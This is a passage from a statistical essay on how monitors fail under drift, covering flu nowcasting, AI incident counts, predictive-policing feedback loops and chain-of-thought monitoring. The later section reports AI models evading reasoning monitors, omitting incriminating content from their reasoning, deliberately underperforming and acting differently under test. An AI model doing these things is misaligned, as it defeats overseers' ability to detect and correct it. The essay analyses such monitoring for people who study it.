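A standard detector that uses labels is supervised risk monitoring, which Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe how it works. Here are the steps for a system that answers questions, with invented numbers:

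1. Before launch, people check 1,000 of the system's answers and find that 10% are wrong.
2. They add a margin for chance. For n answers and an accepted risk δ that the margin is too small, one suitable margin is √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With δ at 5%, it is 3.9 percentage points, so the true error rate before launch was probably no higher than 13.9%.
3. They choose how much deterioration to tolerate, say 5 points, which puts the alarm line at 18.9%.
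4. After launch, they check a fresh random batch of answers at every step and average the error rates of all the batches so far.
5. They subtract a second margin from this running average, which gives a lower bound on the true average.
6. They raise an alarm once the lower bound is above 18.9%.

The margin in step 5 must be wider than usual because people check the result repeatedly. Independent weekly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. Supervised risk monitoring uses a bound that holds at all time steps at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two accepted risks, however the data shift.

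This reliability makes the detector slow. Suppose the system's error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 200 steps. Even if the monitor knew whether every answer was correct, the running average would take another 67 steps to pass 15%. If the jump came after 2,000 steps, it would take 667. Averages over long periods can also hide short failures in flu data. Cook and colleagues found that the original Flu Trends model correlated well with CDC figures over the 2009 pandemic as a whole, but not during its first wave.

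### Refitting every week

The usual repair for a stale model is to refit it on recent reference data. ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", does this with the following equation:

**y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ y(t − j) + Σ βᵢ Xᵢ(t) + ε(t)**

Here y(t) is the CDC's figure for the percentage of visits that were for flu-like illness in week t, on the log-odds scale that Flu Trends also used. The first sum runs over the CDC figures for the previous 52 weeks, and the second over the logarithms of the current search volumes for 100 queries. The constant μ and the weights α and β are estimated by fitting the model, and ε is the error.

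Yang and colleagues refit the equation every week on the latest 104 weeks. The equation has 153 unknowns, so with only 104 data points ordinary regression has no unique answer. They add a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. On average, 14 of the 100 queries kept a nonzero weight each week. The early list of candidates included "basketball standings" and "march vacation", but the fit often gave such queries no weight.

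ARGO was tested on past data from March 2009 to July 2015, with only earlier CDC reports used for each estimate. The table shows its root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's CDC figure.

| Method | Whole period | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Flu Trends plus the last three CDC figures | 0.91 | 1.28 |
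| The last three CDC figures | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Last week's CDC figure, repeated | 1 | 1 |
| Flu Trends alone | 2.22 | 4.45 |

An error of 1 corresponds to 0.35 percentage points over the whole period and 0.50 in 2012–13. ARGO had the lowest error in every regular season from 2010–11 on, but during the 2009 pandemic, Flu Trends combined with recent CDC figures had a slightly lower error (0.58 against ARGO's 0.64). Using the CDC's first published figures instead of the later corrected ones barely changed ARGO's results.

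Refitting alone does not explain the gap, because Yang and colleagues also refitted the two methods based on the last three CDC figures, using the same two-year window. Flu Trends supplied a single number each week, so refitting could only change the weight given to that number. ARGO can drop one query whose meaning has changed and keep the rest. It also uses a full year of flu history, and the comparison does not show how much each of these two advantages contributed.

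ARGO still made mistakes when the link changed suddenly. At the start of the 2009 outbreak, data from earlier seasons pulled its estimate too low, and the next refit gave less weight to past flu figures and more to searches. When searches surged in the winter of 2012–13, ARGO missed the peak by one week, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends by the same measure. Yang and colleagues warn that an abrupt change to the search engine would reduce ARGO's accuracy. They expect it to recover quickly, but they had not tested it on such a change.

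### One data point

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, call the forecasting method in the table's "last week's figure, repeated" row the recency heuristic. They compared it with Flu Trends over all the weeks for which Google published estimates, from March 2007 to August 2015. The recency heuristic had a mean absolute error of 0.20 percentage points, and Flu Trends had an error of 0.38. With the CDC's first published figures, where available, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42.

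The paper attributes the result to the data the rule leaves out. The rule uses no data from previous winters, so a spring outbreak does not distort its estimates, and it uses no search data, so news coverage cannot inflate them. The paper also tested a rule that repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier. That rule missed swine flu and had an error of 0.73.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues take this as evidence for simple rules in fast-changing situations. *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* replies that they should not confuse simplicity with adaptability, and that big-data models still have a role. ARGO's results support the reply. It is far more complicated than the recency rule, yet its mean absolute error over the whole period was 35% lower. Both ARGO and the recency rule take in each new CDC figure as it arrives.

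The recency rule is still a useful minimum standard, since a monitor that cannot beat it adds nothing to the reference series. But the rule is always a week behind. If flu rises from 2% to 3% to 4.5% over three weeks, the rule gives 2% when the true figure is 3%, then 3% when it is 4.5%. It also works only where a trustworthy figure comes out every week.

### How much history to use

Anyone refitting a model has to decide how far back the data should go. A short window contains little data, so chance has a large effect on the fit, while a long window includes data from before the link changed.

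A simple case shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a model has to learn one number, such as the usual gap between a search-based estimate and the CDC's figure. Each week gives a measurement of the gap with random error σ, and the true gap drifts by d a week. Averaging the last n weeks gives

**mean squared error ≈ σ²/n + (dn/2)²**

The first term is the error from chance, which shrinks as the window grows. The second is the error from stale data, because the average measurement is about n/2 weeks old. The best window is n = (2σ²/d²)^(1/3). If σ is 1 point and d is 0.05 points a week, the best window is about nine weeks, with a typical error of 0.40 points. A two-week window gives an error of 0.71 points, and a one-year window gives 1.31. If the drift were five times slower, the best window would be about 27 weeks.

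Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, measured this with real flu data from January 2010 to September 2013. They refitted two models every week, one using past CDC figures only and one that also used Flu Trends, and tried four window lengths. These are the median absolute errors, in percentage points:

| Window | CDC figures only | With Flu Trends |
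|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.082 |
| 8 weeks | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 16 weeks | 0.095 | 0.075 |
| 32 weeks | 0.095 | 0.067 |

A four-week window was clearly too short. Beyond eight weeks, the length made little difference, so in those years the benefit of more data roughly offset the harm from using older data. Search data helped most with the shortest window, reducing the mean absolute error by 52.7% at four weeks and by 16.0% at 32 weeks.

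The best length also depends on the model. ARGO needs a longer window because it has far more weights to estimate, and a window of less than a year might not contain a flu season. But four weeks after a sudden change, only 4 of the 104 weeks in its window come from the new conditions. No single length is best for both steady drift and a sudden break, and a forecaster cannot know in advance which is coming.

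### The pandemic as a test

The link between flu searches and flu-like illness weakened suddenly when COVID-19 emerged. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* (Cai and Sousa-Pinto, 2022) compared flu searches with the CDC's figures for flu-like illness. The rank correlation between them fell from 0.902 in the year before the first confirmed US COVID-19 infection, on 21 January 2020, to 0.643 in the year after. Over the same two years, the correlation between flu searches and news coverage of flu stayed about the same, at 0.707 and then 0.746.

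They also used data from the four previous years to forecast the number of flu searches. Actual searches were above the forecast's 95% range in 6 of the first 13 weeks and within it for the rest of the year. This resembles the news week in the imaginary town. Cai and Sousa-Pinto think media coverage is the likely cause, though their correlations cannot prove it.

The CDC series had changed too. COVID-19 causes fever and cough, so its patients could count as having flu-like illness. *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2* adds that if people with other complaints stayed away from the doctor in March 2020, the share of visits for flu-like illness would have risen even if no more people had it. Some of the fall in correlation may therefore reflect changes in the CDC series. Refitting would not have solved this, because it would have matched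 the model to the distorted figures.

Phone location data had a similar problem. Early in the pandemic, researchers used them as a proxy for contact between people. *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission* examined 52 countries and found that the relationship between movement and transmission changed in 80% of them after governments relaxed strict controls. In those countries, movement explained a median of 74% of the variation in transmission before the change and 30% afterwards. In Colorado, according to *Estimating the Impact of Statewide Policies to Reduce Spread*, hospital admissions simulated from movement data followed the real ones until late April 2020, when people began to go out more but infectious contact stayed low.

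A likely reason is that a trip outside had become less dangerous. *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data* (Bergman and Fishman, 2023) studied 99 countries and found a weaker link between movement and transmission where governments required masks. The phones still recorded movement correctly, but the same movement led to fewer infections.

### Monitoring AI models with few labels

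A company that runs an AI model has no CDC to tell it every week how often the model was wrong. It can pay people to check a few outputs, or have another model grade many outputs cheaply and less reliably. Zhang and colleagues' method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, combines the two:

**error rate = grader's rate on unchecked outputs + (human rate − grader's rate on checked outputs)**

Suppose a grader marks 12% of 1,500 unchecked outputs as wrong. On another 100 outputs, people find 15 errors and the grader finds 10. The grader seems to undercount errors by 5 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. This estimate is right on average even with a poor grader, because the checked outputs are used to correct its bias. A good grader also makes the estimate less variable. The full method weights the grader's figures using past data, then raises alarms by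 the same steps as supervised risk monitoring.

The method assumes that every step has at least one true label and that the checked and unchecked outputs are random draws from the same current traffic. If people checked only outputs that looked suspicious, the correction would be wrong. The method assumes nothing about how accurate the grader is or how the data shift.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered benchmark questions. Each step had one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones. From step 200 they added harder questions, chosen because a larger model had failed them. The true running error passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and supervised risk monitoring, which used only the checked answers, raised one at about step 530.

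The delay therefore fell from about 250 steps to 220. In tests with different graders, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest grader and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In an image-recognition test, the limit was passed at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800. An existing method that used no true labels never raised an alarm. The false-alarm rate stayed below its target, as the theory guarantees, but the default settings allow up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. A company that wanted fewer false alarms would have to wait longer or check more outputs.

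Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to avoid constant labelling. They monitor safety classifiers, models that read each prompt and response and either pass or block it. A pass can be wrong only if the content was harmful, and a block only if it was harmless. They therefore train two small models, called probes, one for passed items and one for blocked items. Each probe reads the classifier's internal activations and estimates the chance that the classifier's verdict breaks the policy of the company using it.

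If the estimated chance of an error is above one half, the system reverses the verdict. It also counts how often the estimates suggest an error, and raises an alarm if the count stays above its normal level. The company waits for this alarm before labelling new data, 300 items at a time, and refitting the probes. If four rounds of this fail, it retrains the classifier itself.

This approach requires access to the classifier's internals, which a company renting a classifier over the internet usually lacks. It also needs a trusted source of labels. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano, whose labels agreed well but not perfectly with human labels. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the corrections caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had let through.

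The test of drift detection used one classifier, Meta's Llama-Guard-3. A category of harm absent from the probes' training data was mixed into the traffic, and its share rose gradually from zero to 30%. Across ten such categories, the monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, by which point about 420 items from the new category would have arrived. On clean traffic it raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's own scores also detected the change in all 100 runs, slightly later (13.4%) but with no false alarms, so the probes' main advantage is in correcting verdicts rather than detecting drift.

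Within the labelling budget, 79 of the 100 cases were successfully repaired, with a median of 600 labels. A repair counted as successful if the refitted probes performed no more than 5 points worse than before the drift. Refitting raised the share of unsafe items caught on held-out data in only 44 of the 79 cases, so many of the other 35 may have needed little repair.

All the drift was artificial. Sandoval and Topcu also acknowledge that changes can go undetected if they don't affect the counts. This happened when they introduced several categories one after another, adding each to the monitor's baseline for normal traffic after repairing the probes. In two of the five sequences, a later category (material harm in one, fraud in the other) did not change the counts enough to raise an alarm. Without an alarm the procedure collects no labels, so a company could not tell whether the new traffic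 was doing any harm. Checking a few random items every day, as Zhang and colleagues' method requires, would give it a way to find out.

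## When the recorded signal changes its meaning

A monitor can also fail when the signal it records comes to mean something else, a problem called proxy drift. This may have happened when Google began suggesting flu searches.

### New products and new definitions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI reports how many moderation measures it takes on its own initiative. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to build an index of AI incidents for insurers. They found that more than 80% of the measures for 2024 were removals of "discoverable links" to shared ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had dropped the feature, and an automated process removed the links in bulk. The 2025 data contain nothing similar.

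Anyone who used the total to track misuse would have seen it fall sharply. If OpenAI had taken 100 other measures in each year, the total would have dropped from more than 500 to 100 with no change in users' behaviour. Trout and colleagues were able to exclude the links from their index only because OpenAI had reported them under a separate heading.

Officials can cause a similar break by changing what counts as a case. For 12 February 2020, health officials in Hubei, the Chinese province where COVID-19 first spread, reported 14,840 new cases, about nine times the 1,638 reported the day before. They had started to include patients whom doctors diagnosed from symptoms and chest scans, without a positive laboratory test. These patients made up 13,332 of the total. The other 1,508 met the old definition, under which new cases had fallen slightly from the day before.

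### What a detector's flags contain

When software decides what enters the record, the number of flags depends on the software's mistakes as well as on the behaviour it looks for:

**flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)**

Suppose a company scans chatbot conversations for fraud, and 20 in every 100,000 are fraudulent. Its detector flags 80% of the fraudulent conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.01% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The company then installs a new version with the same sensitivity but a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

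| Per 100,000 conversations | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent conversations | 20 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 16 |
| False alarms | 10 | 50 |
| All flags | 26 | 66 |

Flags increase by a factor of two and a half while fraud stays the same. Correcting for the detector's errors with the old error rates exaggerates the increase further. Solving the formula for the true rate gives (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate). With the old rates, this comes to 70 per 100,000, three and a half times the real figure.

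The company might easily miss the change when it tests the new version. In a test on 1,000 harmless conversations, the old detector has a 90% chance of raising no false alarms, and the new one has a 61% chance. This small difference can more than double the count in use, because harmless conversations outnumber fraudulent ones by about 5,000 to 1.

Better detection also raises the count. If sensitivity rises from 40% to 80% and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.01%, flags rise from 18 to 26 per 100,000. Fraud would appear to have risen 44% to a reader of the company's transparency report, even though the actual rate had not changed.

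### Account bans and abuse reports

AI companies publish several counts of this kind. Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, and two of the four series in their incident index come from company disclosures. For Anthropic, they averaged the number of accounts it banned and the number of pieces of content it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. For OpenAI, they averaged the number of reports it made to the same centre, notices it received under the EU law and moderation measures it took itself.

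They warn that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that the criteria for detecting and reporting them may change over time. The figures also mix harms that happened with harms the company prevented, since a ban may stop someone before they do any damage.

From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's combined count of actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Assuming false alarms are negligible, the true rate of violations per message fell by about 56% if OpenAI's sensitivity doubled over the year, and rose by 75% if it halved. Faster message growth outside the EU would also lower the ratio by itself, because the messages are counted worldwide but two of the three OpenAI counts cover only the EU.

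Trout and colleagues found that their whole incident index grew much more slowly than usage. They argue that the company figures probably overstate the growth in incidents, which would make the real decline per use even larger. That is reasonable as long as detection is improving. If a company cut its enforcement staff, it would issue fewer bans, and its figures would understate the growth in incidents.

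Trout and colleagues also recalculated the ratio of incidents to usage after leaving out one or two series. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations. The exception left only company disclosures in the incident index, which then rose to 145.8 times its 2023 level. They attribute this rise to missing data for 2023, so company disclosures alone cannot yet support a trend in either direction.

### When a monitor shapes its own data

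People act on a monitor's estimates, and their actions can change what enters the record next. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where officers should patrol. Officers record the crimes they come across, so a district with more patrols generates more records, and the software then sends more patrols there.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. They needed a measure of drug use that did not depend on the police, so they created a simulated population with the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square used drugs. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than in the areas outside them.

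Lum and Isaac then applied an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. The algorithm, which its developers adapted from models of earthquakes and aftershocks, predicts the crime rate in each grid square as

**predicted rate = μ + Σ θω e^(−ωt)**

μ is the square's background rate, the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, and t is the time since each one. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by θω, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. The equation has no term for how many officers were present to record crimes. Under the 2011 predictions, police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal.

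To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that targeted patrols would find 20% more crime, and they added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm's estimates increasingly concentrated crime in the squares it had already targeted. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows how the algorithm responds to feedback but not how strong that feedback is in a real city.

### The urn model and its correction

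*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the effect with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour represents one of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is the system's estimate of the red district's share of crime.

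Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 100%. Chance in the early draws determines where the police go, and the records they collect there then seem to justify sending them.

If the crime rates differ, even slightly, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. For example, if the rates are 10% in the red district and 11% in the black one, and patrols are split evenly, the red district supplies 10/21 of the new balls, or 47.6%. Its share of the balls therefore falls below half, so it gets fewer patrols, and its share falls again.

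This result applies to the very long run. With rates this close and no chance variation, the number of black balls would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before the red district's share fell from 50% to 10%. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter much more than the one-point difference in crime.

The effect is much faster when the gap between areas is wider and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed per round. One area had 56.7% of the pair's estimated drug crime, but within 1,000 simulated days the model was sending it every patrol.

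Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop, because people can phone the police from a district that has no patrols. Ensign and colleagues gave reported and police-discovered crimes equal weight, and assumed that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. The model still settled on the wrong share, but by their formula that share is about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%.

The correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover, dropping a larger share of the records from districts the police visit more often. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, so that officers discover a crime on 10% of their visits to either one. Over 1,000 days, the police make 900 visits to the first district and 100 to the second, and record 90 crimes and 10 crimes respectively. The system drops 90% of the first district's records and 10% of the second's, leaving 9 from each.

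In general, each district adds records in proportion to its own crime rate multiplied by both districts' patrol shares. The patrol shares cancel when the two districts are compared, so the ratio of their new records equals the ratio of their crime rates. Survey statisticians use a related method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled, giving less weight to answers from people with a higher chance of selection.

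Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to the data going into PredPol's algorithm, leaving the algorithm unchanged. In 300 simulated years, the uncorrected predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones varied around the true ratio. The corrected predictions were still noisy, partly because the method discards so much data (82 of the 100 records in the example above). The correction also relies on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work if officers search more aggressively in one district.

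### Objections to the policing studies

Lum and Isaac responded to critics of their choice of data in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. Some critics said that PredPol uses crime reports and not arrests. Lum and Isaac replied that the Oakland data included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest. Critics also said that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum and Isaac answered that most drug use happens indoors, often in a private home, and that the feedback result does not depend on where people take drugs. To the objection that PredPol does not predict drug crime, they replied that they had chosen drug crime because a health survey offered an independent comparison.

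The last reply explains the choice, but the result is still limited. Police discover many drug offences themselves, whereas victims usually report burglaries. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most place-based systems rely mainly on crimes that the public reports. In that case, they say, any loop would direct police towards places where residents are calling for help. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

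Their evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, chosen at random between one made by the algorithm and one made by a police analyst. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Inside the target areas, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked areas with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

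The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether arrests were biased under both. It is also a weak test of feedback, because days using the algorithm alternated with days using the analysts' maps within the same divisions. Crimes that officers discovered on an algorithm day entered records that the analysts could use the next day, so feedback could have affected both sides of the comparison.

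Much of the case for runaway feedback is still theoretical. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that police in Baltimore were spread more evenly on the first day than about a year later, but only in simulation. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) criticises research on feedback loops for using data only to validate theoretical models. It calls for records that follow a real system through each round of recommendations, human responses and retraining.

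The same feedback loop arises whenever a team looks harder where it has found something before. An AI company would create one by using past bans to decide which accounts to review and then training its detector on the results. Reviewing some accounts at random would show what the targeted reviews were missing. If the company also recorded each account's chance of being reviewed, it could weight the results to correct for uneven selection.

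### People who manipulate the record

People who know that someone is watching a signal may change it on purpose, and they have more to gain from faking it as more people rely on it. For example, political campaigns and companies, aware that journalists follow Twitter, have used tactics to make their candidate or product trend.

Lum and Isaac cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016. Users of the message board 4chan coordinated to flood it with offensive tweets, which became part of its training data. Tay began to produce similar tweets, and Microsoft put its account on hold within a day. A monitor that learns from public posts has the same weakness. A coordinated group could flood it with complaints about a rival's product, and the record would then reflect the group's effort as well as the product's faults.

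### Reasoning text as a proxy

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers have other models read this text, the *chain of thought*, for signs of cheating or deception. The text is a proxy for what the model is doing and may leave some of it out.

OpenAI uses the word *monitorability* for how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. Its paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change the model's situation in a controlled way, such as by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can find evidence in the text that the change affected the model's behaviour. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and ask the monitor which steps the model took. In the rest, researchers can check directly whether the model did something, such as cheat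 on a coding task, and compare the result with the monitor's prediction.

The main score in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) is sensitivity × specificity. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful cases and has a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. The score is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how many flags a monitor will raise when the behaviour is rare. Both fraud detectors in the earlier example would score 0.80, although one raises two and a half times as many flags as the other.

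In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitoring the reasoning worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers in almost every setting, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Scores were very low on one test, which looked for reasoning about how to please the user. Monitorability did not fall much over two large training runs, but OpenAI cautioned that these were only two data points.

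Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found models' written reasoning informative. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), they had a language model grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. They warned that models could lose these qualities if training or model design changes, and that their method does not replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

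In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding coded reasoning in ordinary text.

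OpenAI's system card for Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reports that the card's measure of how well a model can control its reasoning text rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

Astra's design may be part of the reason. According to Forkast, it uses a technique called recurrent depth, which leaves less legible traces. But the safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer read the models' reasoning at all.

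The safety overview also reports an encouraging result, which this decline makes hard to interpret. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Assuming false alarms were negligible, Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol if the monitor was equally sensitive to both models, but about as often if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. The overview does not give the monitor's sensitivity on these tasks for either model.

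OpenAI also bases its claim that Astra is better aligned on other evidence, including tests of whether it respects security restrictions and stays within its authorised scope. The company says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. A real improvement is therefore plausible, but the drop in flags alone cannot show how large it is. The test results are also uncertain, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

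### Repairs and their costs

A company can keep an old version of its detector and run it unchanged on a sample of new traffic. This *frozen* detector removes one source of change. If its flags stay at 26 per 100,000 while the new version's rise to 66, the new version caused the jump. But the frozen detector costs money to maintain, and it gradually misses more as people find new forms of misuse. It also cannot solve the problem with Astra, because an unchanged monitor can become less sensitive when the model it reads starts to write differently.

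Another repair is to apply the new method to old data. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from OpenAI in which this removed a false alarm about monitorability. An evaluation tested whether a monitor could tell when a model was deliberately underperforming. Late in a training run, the score appeared to drop, as if the model had begun to hide what it was doing.

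The evaluation compared 30 answers to each problem under normal conditions with 30 under conditions meant to induce underperformance. It kept a problem if wrong answers were even slightly more common in the second set. Late in training, the model had almost stopped underperforming, so many of the problems were kept by chance. The monitor then lost points for failing to detect underperformance that had not happened.

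Guan and colleagues' new filter uses 60% of the answers to decide whether a problem shows a clear enough effect, and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. From about step 600 of the training run, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, which put them below OpenAI's minimum for reporting a result. The apparent drop disappeared, but the new method left no evidence about monitorability at those steps. OpenAI also used it to publish results for several older models, including GPT-5 and o3, so that readers could compare them with later ones.

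Re-scoring works only if the company still has the old data or can still run the old model. Keeping customer conversations for re-scoring means storing private material for longer, perhaps longer than the company has promised. Outsiders who have only the annual total of bans cannot re-score them.

A company can also run the old and new detectors side by side before switching. To get one continuous series, it then has to choose how to join their results. In the fraud example, the new detector raised 66 flags to the old one's 26, so an analyst might multiply the old figures by 2.5. But if fraud then doubled to 40 per 100,000, the old detector would raise 42 flags and the new one 82, a ratio of less than 2. Adding 40 flags to the old figures would work in both cases, because the new detector differs only in raising 40 more false alarms. To know which adjustment is right, people have to read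 samples of the conversations on which the detectors disagree and of those that neither flagged.

Running two detectors on all traffic roughly doubles the computing bill. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers already has a "significant compute cost". A random sample would be much cheaper, but a sample of 10,000 would contain only about two cases of a behaviour that occurs in 20 of every 100,000 conversations.

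Developers can also try to preserve reasoning text as a proxy. OpenAI found in 2025 that a smaller model reasoning for longer could come close to a larger model's performance and be easier to monitor. It calls the extra computing and slightly weaker performance a "monitorability tax". A company that accepts these drawbacks alone may fall behind its competitors. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

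## When the data leave out people and events

Some people and events never enter a monitor's data, like the infants whose coats the school cook never counted. Collecting more data usually does not correct the error this causes. A larger sample reduces random error, but it is usually just as unrepresentative, and its size makes the wrong answer look precise.

### Meng's identity

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 255 million American adults have had a vaccine, and has records for 250,000 of them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between the average in the records and the average in the population is always the product of three factors:

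**error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ**

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the records and the quantity measured. It is zero if vaccinated and unvaccinated people are equally likely to appear, and positive if vaccinated people are more likely to. The second factor depends on f, the share of the population in the records. It is zero when the records cover everybody and grows as coverage shrinks. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much people differ. If everyone had the same vaccination status, σ would be zero and one record would be enough. For a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, σ is 0.5, its highest possible value.

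The identity assumes that the recorded values are correct, but it holds however people came to be in the data. In the derivation, R is 1 for each person who appears in the records and 0 for everyone else. The average in the records differs from the population average by the covariance of R with the quantity measured, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of R. Dividing by f gives Meng's formula.

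In the example, f is about 0.00098, which makes the second factor about 31.9. If ρ is 0.005 and σ is 0.5, the error is 0.005 × 31.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points. If half of all adults are vaccinated, the records will show 58%. The usual margin of error for 250,000 records is 0.2 points either way, so the researcher would be very confident in a figure that is 8 points too high.

Another way to express the damage is to ask how large a random sample would do equally well. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error makes σ² cancel, and solving for m gives

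**effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) ÷ ρ²**

For these records it comes to about 39. A quarter of a million records are worth a random sample of 39 people.

A correlation of 0.005 here means that about 11.4 of every 10,000 vaccinated people are in the records, compared with 8.2 of every 10,000 unvaccinated people. Vaccinated people are therefore 38% more likely to appear. The correlation is small only because so few people from either group appear. In a random sample from a population this large, the correlation would typically be about 80 times smaller.

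Meng describes a *Big Data Paradox*: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the researcher gathered another 250,000 records in the same way, vaccinated people would still be 38% more likely to appear and make up 58% of the total. So the error would stay at 8 points while the margin of error shrank further.

Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large election survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to the survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would measure Trump's support as accurately as a random sample of about 400.

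Volume helps when the data cover most of the population. Meng compares an administrative dataset that covers 80% of a population with a random survey that invites 1% of it and has a 60% response rate. The dataset gives the better estimate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the limit would be about 13 times. But nobody can calculate the correlation from the dataset alone, because it leaves out everyone with an R of 0.

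### Three vaccine surveys

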